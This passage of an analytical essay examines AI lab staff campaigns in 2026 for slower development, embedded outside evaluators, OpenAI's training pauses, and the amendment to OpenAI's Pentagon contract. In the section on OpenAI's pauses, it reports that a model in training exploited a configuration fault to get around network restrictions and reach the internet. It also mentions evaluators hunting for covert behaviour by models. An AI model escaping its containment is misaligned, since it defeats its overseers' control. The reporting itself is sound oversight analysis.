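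Many of their colleagues already knew all this. "Jacob took the group chat public," one Anthropic employee wrote, according to the New York Times report in The Irish Times. Six of the dozen employees interviewed described the appeals to executives for a pause, but there was no sign that anyone had threatened to stop work if the executives refused. Two people said some colleagues joked about having lost count of the open letters they had signed.

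The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that Coxon called on other staff to rethink their work. That request is addressed to individuals, so a company can't grant it. Fortune (2026) criticized posts like Coxon's for leaving the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next".

Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two days after Coxon resigned. It had started as a side project to create stronger safeguards and help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin said that employees considering leaving should also ask how they could use their leverage if they stayed. By December there was no public sign that the group had organised a refusal to work.

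At a staff meeting the same week, Altman told employees that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival labs, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until there were widely recognised safety standards. Under this offer, OpenAI would give up nothing unless its rivals also agreed.

### Amodei's essay

On Saturday 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay of 3,800 words. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," wrote Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He was not proposing to stop training. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had. He set out three steps:

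1. Each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. They check whether the lab is keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess models during training as well as afterwards.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law would otherwise get in the way.
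3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

The other labs' leaders replied quickly. Altman called outside evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right" but promised nothing specific. Hassabis also gave his support.

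Coxon's resignation certainly helped create an audience for Amodei's essay and may have affected when he published it, but it probably didn't give him the idea. He wrote that he had been convinced by AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI and by the July incident at OpenAI. Anthropic had been discussing a slowdown since June. Alberto Romero noted in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers thought the essay was marketing before the share sale.

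The employees who wanted a pause didn't get one. In November, Amodei again described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He had instead offered the employees a way for outsiders to check on the company.

### What the labs had done by December

On 29 September the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the one-page accord asks each company for four layers of control: internal controls to detect dangerous capabilities, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees everything.

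President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. It also sets no limit on how fast anyone may develop AI. An outside auditor could be much less intrusive than a team with staff badges, so a company could comply with the accord without doing what Amodei proposed.

Anthropic began to carry out its promise in October by giving six people from METR office space, company hardware and access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may publish its findings without prior approval, but Anthropic can remove details such as customer data and some facts about how it designs its models. The company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

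Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how much a lab can still withhold. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, the trend that worried Amodei most. For this study, Anthropic could remove any information that wasn't already public, a wider right than the one it had described in October. METR reported that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where the removals mattered, but readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

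OpenAI signed agreements with the outside groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside the company looking for signs that models work covertly against their developers. But OpenAI decides what each group needs to see, and Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

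In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of groups but says the arrangement falls short of what Altman promised in September. He adds that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. This illustrates how a weaker promise can be useful to a company that has already made a stronger one. There is no clear public sign that Google, Meta or xAI has given evaluators comparable access.

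Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks. It said it made this decision independently of any safety incidents, according to TechCrunch as cited by the Greek trade site InfoCom (2026). It isn't clear whether this delay was the month-long pause mentioned in coverage of its share prospectus.

In his second essay Amodei called for a law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and the pace of all frontier development. Hours later Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Society could raise these limits as safety techniques improved, but they didn't say who would enforce them. They suggested measuring capability partly by how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI published its own models' scores over time. Outsiders can't check those scores because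 they come from the company's internal code.

### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

OpenAI slowed its own work three times in about six weeks, and gave a reason each time.

| Decision | Date | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, for two weeks | Announced 18 August | The July incident, and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability |
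| Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days | 20 September to 1 October | A model in training had gained limited access to the internet |
| Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October | Reported 28 September | The model fell short of its safety standards |

Both pauses followed security incidents, and the shelved release followed failed tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the reasons for the August pause. That pause may have begun before the company announced it, since Altman said in late July that the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The September pause began after a model used a configuration fault to get around the company's network restrictions, according to the Chinese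 technology site IT之家 (2026).

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) presented the pauses and the GPT-6.1 Astra decision as examples of taking more time to meet the company's safety standards. It didn't mention letters, resignations or requests from staff.

The dates don't point to staff pressure either. The August pause came three weeks before Coxon resigned. The September pause began 12 days after his post, but it also began with a security failure that would have given managers a reason to stop anyway. Staff pressure could still have made executives more willing to pause, or to pause for longer, but only people inside OpenAI would know. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers as the pause ended, so its greater caution with models didn't make it more tolerant of employees whose conduct it disliked.

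Staff did affect the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra through their ordinary work. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, who had signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests. Employees design these tests and report the results. When a company has promised to meet a standard before a release, an honest test report can delay a model without anyone threatening to leave. But executives still decide whether to accept the result. OpenAI also gave up less by holding this model back than it would have by abandoning it for good, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

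OpenAI has since tried to make such checks routine. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a developer should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a rule would give safety staff a regular opportunity to object, but it could become mere paperwork if nobody has the authority to stop a run when the safety case is weak.

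### Choosing one lab over another

Amodei describes one way workers' choices change what labs do. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, and he says many joined because of a particular safety practice or other policy. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates tell them this.

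A candidate with two offers loses little by refusing one, and the rejected lab learns exactly what it would have to change. In Albert Hirschman's terms, this combines exit with voice, and it happens before the candidate has any unvested shares to lose. It resembles the warning that Google's employees gave in 2018 about recruiting. But Amodei names no company or practice, and he has an interest in showing that Anthropic's example improves the industry. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi also cautions that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may give the reasons they think the company's staff want to hear, which would mislead its rivals about what attracts recruits.

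This method can spread a practice that one lab has already adopted, but it can't do much to advance a demand that every lab rejects, such as an immediate pause.

### Why labs say they can't slow down alone

Executives cite competition first. Axios describes the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by acting selfishly but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In an invented example, two labs each choose to slow down or race. The figures are what each outcome is worth to one lab, in billions of dollars, counting its sales and its share of the harm from a possible disaster.

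| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab slows down | 12 | 3 |
| Lab races | 15 | 8 |

Racing is worth more to the lab whatever its rival does. Both labs therefore race and get $8 billion each, although each would get $12 billion if both slowed down. An open letter doesn't change these payoffs. If a government fined any lab $6 billion for racing, the payoffs in the bottom row would fall to $9 billion and $2 billion, and both labs would slow down. Strikes could have the same effect if they cost each lab $6 billion whenever it raced. Either penalty would require somebody to know which labs were racing, which is the best argument for putting evaluators inside them.

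Real labs have more freedom than this example allows, since OpenAI paused for 11 days and Anthropic delayed its pretraining for six weeks without any agreement. OpenAI said its pause hurt its competitive position and that it makes such choices without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards. A lab can apparently withstand a delay of a few weeks, but the dilemma becomes more serious when a slowdown might last long enough for a rival to take the lead.

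The same problem is harder to solve with China, because American labs can't place evaluators in Chinese ones. Amodei thinks that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. Romero recounts that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. But the White House has since set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline is a small step towards the international effort that the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" asked for.

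Share sales also give labs a reason to keep developing AI, since investors pay for growth. OpenAI said in September that it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Anthropic sold its shares in November, about ten weeks after Amodei's essay.

Antitrust law gives AI labs little excuse for not acting individually on safety. Two people told the New York Times that the labs feared legal trouble if they agreed to pause, which is a reasonable fear about a pact between competitors. But each lab can admit evaluators, publish test results or delay its own model without consulting its competitors. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

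### Telling legislators and the public

Letters and resignations can still matter if they reach people with the power to regulate the labs. After Coxon resigned, members of Congress including Senators Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley, who agree on little else, called for investigations and regulation. Representative Ro Khanna called the outpouring from employees "a wake-up call" and said Congress should create an agency to regulate AI.

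Employees can tell legislators things that other critics can't, such as whether their colleagues' private fears match what executives say in public. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist of the lab Thinking Machines, said when he signed "Pacing the Frontier" that it helped to establish "common knowledge", meaning that people know a fact and know that others know it too. A researcher who thinks she is alone in her fears may keep quiet, but she can raise them with less risk of seeming extreme once more than a thousand people in the industry have signed the same statement. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for regulation, said fear of looking alarmist had kept people silent for years, and described the public statements of September as "a bit of a dam break".

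The July incident had also alarmed politicians, so their interest wasn't due only to employees. By early December that interest hadn't produced a federal law on the pace of AI development. The main result in Washington was the voluntary accord, and companies helped to shape what came next by publishing their own proposals for legislation. Employees who want stricter rules than their bosses do would have to tell Congress separately, because a statement that Amodei can sign includes only what they and he agree on.

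## Testing whether a campaign caused a change

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 while employees across the industry were asking for more caution. Each pause followed a security failure that gave the company its own reason to stop, though a campaigner could still count both as victories. Neither organisers nor executives are reliable judges of such claims. Organisers like to take credit because supporters want to hear that they made a difference, and executives like to deny giving way because admitting it would encourage the next campaign.

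### Six questions about a claimed victory

1. Did the change follow the pressure? The date that matters is when the firm decided, which may be weeks before it announced anything. Internal messages, court testimony and dated drafts of a contract can establish it.
2. Does the change match the demand? A match on an unusual detail is the best evidence, because few other causes would have produced it.
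3. Did similar firms that faced no campaign also change? If so, the campaign probably added little. Amazon's pause on police facial recognition, for example, came just after IBM had abandoned the technology.
4. What else could explain it? A lawsuit, a security failure, a faulty product or a bigger customer may have pushed the firm the same way. For each rival cause, ask what else would have happened if it were the true one.
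5. Did the new text change practice? Any customer can check whether a product is back on sale. Checking a contract or an internal rule takes an auditor, an employee or a court.
6. Did it last? Google's promise not to build AI for weapons looked like a permanent success for more than six years.

Comparing firms also gives a rough measure of how much credit a campaign deserves. Suppose activists target ten companies and four change, while three of ten similar companies change without any campaign. About three of the four would have changed anyway, so the campaigns caused about one change, and an organiser who claims all four exaggerates roughly fourfold. The comparison fails if activists pick the companies that were already closest to giving in.

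One common error is to count an announcement as a result, as Brayden King's studies did. Another is to overlook failed campaigns, which makes a tactic look more reliable than it is. It is also a mistake to rule out a campaign's influence just because the firm gave another reason for its decision.

### What OpenAI changed in its Pentagon contract

OpenAI agreed on Friday 27 February 2026 to supply its models to the Pentagon's classified networks, and announced new terms the following Monday. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, quotes parts of both versions but not the whole contract.

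| Subject | First version | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | "All lawful purposes" | No change announced |
| Surveillance at home | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans |
| Purchased data | Not mentioned | The limit covers deliberate tracking with personal data bought from companies |
| Military intelligence agencies | Must obey surveillance laws | The Pentagon "affirmed" that they won't use OpenAI's services, but OpenAI quoted no clause |
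| Autonomous weapons | The AI won't direct them independently where law or policy requires human control | No change announced |

The line on purchased data is the most important addition. Data brokers sell records of people's phone locations, online reading and spending. Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026) reports that the first version restricted only "private information", which would have left such data available to the military. AI makes this gap more serious because a model can combine millions of scattered records into profiles of individuals.

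### From Friday's deal to Monday's amendment

- **By Wednesday 25 February.** Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, calls Sam Altman while looking for a replacement for Anthropic, according to Hvylya, citing a New Yorker investigation.
- **Thursday 26 February.** Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects the Pentagon's terms.
- **Friday 27 February, afternoon.** President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. Just afterwards, Altman tells OpenAI's staff that the Pentagon is willing to write the company's "red lines" into a contract, as Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*, reports. He announces the agreement a few hours later.
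- **Saturday 28 February.** OpenAI publishes part of the contract, and Americans begin deleting ChatGPT in unusual numbers. That night Altman answers questions on X and says the deal "was definitely rushed", according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*.
- **Monday 2 March, morning.** Chalk messages cover the pavement outside OpenAI's San Francisco offices. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist there, posts that he doesn't think the deal was worth it.
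- **Monday 2 March, evening.** Altman publishes the new terms on X, having first sent them to employees. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says Pentagon Deal Looked ‘Sloppy’* (2026) carries a timestamp of 9:58 p.m. in Washington.
- **Tuesday 3 March.** Axios reports that the two sides have agreed on the wording but not formally signed it. Altman faces his staff at a company-wide meeting.

Altman admitted in Monday's post that "we shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday" and that the deal had looked opportunistic and sloppy. He still defended the deal on Tuesday, calling it "a complex but the right decision" with "extremely difficult brand consequences", according to The News International's *Sam Altman responds to criticism over OpenAI’s Pentagon AI contract*.

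### Did lost users force the change?

The timing is consistent with the boycott having led OpenAI to amend its Pentagon deal, and several news reports treated it as proof. QuitGPT said about 700,000 people had joined its boycott before the deal existed. The Standard's *OpenAI to amend Pentagon deal to ensure surveillance safeguards following 700000 boycotts* reported that figure as the number of users who had cancelled their subscriptions after the deal. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* (2026) said a jump in one-star reviews forced OpenAI into damage control, though the jump started from a very low base.

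OpenAI had lost a trivial amount of revenue by Monday, and cancellations can't explain the details of what it changed. Executives can infer from a fall in subscriptions that people are angry, but not that they should close a gap in the rules on purchased location records. QuitGPT itself hadn't demanded limits on surveillance before the deal.

The amendment didn't bring users back immediately either. Lee reports that uninstalls rose another 8% on 3 March, the day after Altman announced the amendment. Some of those users may not have heard the news, while others objected to any military contract, so the amendment didn't address their complaint.

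Users may still have influenced OpenAI by creating bad publicity. Altman's remark about brand consequences suggests that he worried about the company's reputation.

### Did the staff force it?

Kahn noted that some of OpenAI's public defence that weekend seemed aimed at its own employees, many of whom had signed the February letter supporting Anthropic's limits. Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, accused the company of accepting "all lawful purposes" and then adding "window dressing" to make the deal look stricter. Altman sent the new terms to employees before the public, which also suggests that he wanted to reassure them.

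OpenAI employees complained partly about how the company had handled its Pentagon deal. One told CNN that many colleagues accepted the need to support the government but thought OpenAI had rushed an important contract (Gold, 2026, *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal*). Nobody is known to have threatened a strike, but executives could reasonably fear resignations, since Anthropic was hiring and many OpenAI researchers had just come to admire it.

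The amendment met only some of the staff's requests. Jasmine Wang, one of the safety researchers OpenAI fired that autumn, asked for independent lawyers to review the new wording. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that other employees and outside analysts wanted independent lawyers to read the full contract and share their analysis with concerned staff.

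### Did lawyers and legislators force it?

Criticism from lawyers and other analysts best explains the content of the amendment. On Saturday, critics asked what would happen if military intelligence agencies used OpenAI's models to analyse commercial data. Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, replied that the company couldn't "protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets". Two days later, the new terms restricted how the Pentagon could use OpenAI's models on such data. That addresses the critics' exact point, though it doesn't strictly contradict Mulligan, since agencies can still buy the data.

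Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, gave the same explanation. TechRadar quoted him as writing that over the weekend it became clear the original language "left legitimate questions unanswered", especially about new ways AI could make legal surveillance possible. As an employee defending OpenAI, Brown may prefer to credit good arguments over bad publicity, but the wording of the amendment supports his explanation.

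The legislators' role is less clear. Senator Ron Wyden had been exposing the Pentagon's purchases of Americans' data since 2021, which helped critics know what to examine. But his criticism of OpenAI's claims appeared in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) on 8 March, six days after the amendment.

### Had OpenAI intended these terms already?

OpenAI had chosen to rule out mass domestic surveillance before the backlash. Altman told employees on Friday afternoon that the contract would do so, and the company listed the limit publicly on Saturday. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), based on papers The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit, reports that an OpenAI contract document dated 27 February has a section called "System Oversight". The government blacked out the whole section, so it shows only that the two sides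 had discussed oversight before the public reaction. None of the papers released for Google or xAI has such a section, but the government had not yet released those companies' contracts for classified networks.

OpenAI probably hadn't planned the particular additions. If the first contract had already covered purchased data, the company could have published the relevant clause when critics attacked the extract. Instead, according to Axios, Altman approached Michael to rework the deal.

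The Pentagon also had to agree, and it did so surprisingly quickly. Anthropic had reportedly sought similar guarantees on purchased data, and the disagreement helped end its talks with the Pentagon on Friday. By Monday the Pentagon had banned Anthropic and needed OpenAI more. As thezvi noted in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, Claude was still the only model running on classified networks, because OpenAI's and xAI's models weren't ready. The Pentagon may also have thought the new wording conceded little. One Pentagon official told Axios that the additions showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place".

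### The most likely explanation

The backlash as a whole very probably caused the amendment. OpenAI defended its original wording on Saturday and had replaced it by Monday night. The war with Iran, which also began that weekend, probably doesn't explain the change, because it gave the Pentagon a reason to want fewer restrictions. Lawyers' criticism seems to have determined what changed, while staff objections and bad publicity made the change urgent. The lost subscription revenue probably mattered least.

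Google is an imperfect comparison. It faced staff protests but no consumer boycott of similar size to OpenAI's, and its classified contract seems to have looser limits on surveillance. The backlash against OpenAI may have caused that difference. But the first version of OpenAI's contract already named specific surveillance laws, so the two companies' terms might have differed anyway.

### Whether the new wording binds the Pentagon

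Charlie Bullock of LawAI said the new wording dealt with surveillance significantly better but didn't address autonomous weapons. Others doubted that it would restrain anyone. The ban covers only "intentional" surveillance, and American agencies have long collected citizens' messages while targeting foreigners and called this incidental. In 2013 the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, told the Senate that the National Security Agency did "not wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans, but leaked documents soon showed that it routinely gathered vast amounts.

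The amendment also ties the ban to existing law. Tech Policy Press argued that the Pentagon's insistence on "any lawful purpose" implies it considers some domestic mass surveillance legal. If so, a ban "consistent with applicable laws" might forbid only what the law already forbids. The passage on purchased data describes how the Pentagon "understands" the ban, which is weaker than a direct prohibition.

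Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept that the Pentagon might not count it as "surveillance" if a model built files on citizens from government and commercial databases. He also doubted that OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon excluded the NSA. Carson isn't a neutral critic, because he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. But Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, said that only publishing the contract could settle such questions. OpenAI says government rules prevent it from publishing the full text because the contract covers a classified system.

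Even the government has been unsure which text is final. Papers released to The Intercept included a clause in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. OpenAI said the clause came from a draft and that the Pentagon had removed it at the company's request.

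The exclusion of intelligence agencies may also be narrower than it sounds. Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that OpenAI had a separate $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, when it announced the amendment. Cyber Command isn't an intelligence agency, but one officer has led both it and the NSA.

OpenAI has some means of enforcing the limits, since it runs the models on its own cloud system, can block requests with automated filters, and has engineers with security clearances working alongside the military. It also says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. But Metz reports in *OpenAI chief Altman tells staff company has no say over Pentagon decisions* that Altman told staff they "do not get to make operational decisions". Outsiders can't tell whether the amendment has stopped the military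 from doing anything.

It is hard even to confirm that the amendment is still in force. In September a spokesperson told The Intercept that OpenAI's "signed agreement" ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, the three limits OpenAI had announced in February. The statement didn't mention the main additions from March, which covered purchased data and the intelligence agencies.

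### What a government order can do

The effect of the Commerce Department's June 2026 order, which kept two of Anthropic's models off the market until 1 July, is much easier to assess. Nothing suggests that the company had planned to withdraw them anyway, and customers could see the models disappear and return.

A government order makes refusal illegal, while a boycott only makes it expensive, and a firm can decide to accept the expense. The government didn't need to recruit participants, keep them angry or worry that they would switch to the free version. No boycott or walkout has taken a frontier lab's products off the market.

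A government issues orders to serve its own aims, which may have little to do with safety. Export controls limit who can obtain a technology, but they don't by themselves require a lab to improve its testing or add safeguards. The same administration had spent the spring punishing Anthropic for keeping two limits on military use. Campaigners who welcome state power over releases have to accept that officials can use it to loosen safety policies as well as tighten them.

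Orders are also easy to undo. The department ended this one by lifting its restrictions. Courts can strike down orders that exceed the law, as a judge did in August with one of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic, but they can't make customers resubscribe.

### Eight campaigns compared

The table applies the six questions to eight campaigns, including failures. A dash means the company made no change to assess. OpenAI's staff won the clearest victory, in November 2023, but they weren't asking for a safety measure.

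| Campaign | Followed the pressure? | Matched the demand? | Similar firms changed too? | Other likely causes | Changed practice? | Lasted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | Yes | Partly | No | Few known | Yes | Pledge ended in 2025 |
| Microsoft, Army headset, 2019 | No change | – | – | – | – | – |
| OpenAI, Altman's return, 2023 | Yes | Mostly | No close comparison | Investors, Microsoft's job offer | Yes | Yes |
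| OpenAI, GPT-4o, August 2025 | Yes | Partly | No close comparison | Few known | Yes | Six months |
| Microsoft, Israeli surveillance, 2024–25 | Yes | Partly | Not known | Press investigation | Yes, for one unit | Not known |
| OpenAI, Pentagon terms, March 2026 | Yes | Partly | Unclear | Existing plans, Pentagon's need for a supplier | Not known | Not confirmed |
| Google, classified work, April 2026 | No change | – | – | – | – | – |
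| Lab staff, slower development, 2026 (OpenAI's pauses) | Unclear | Partly | Anthropic also delayed training | Security failures | Yes | About two weeks each |
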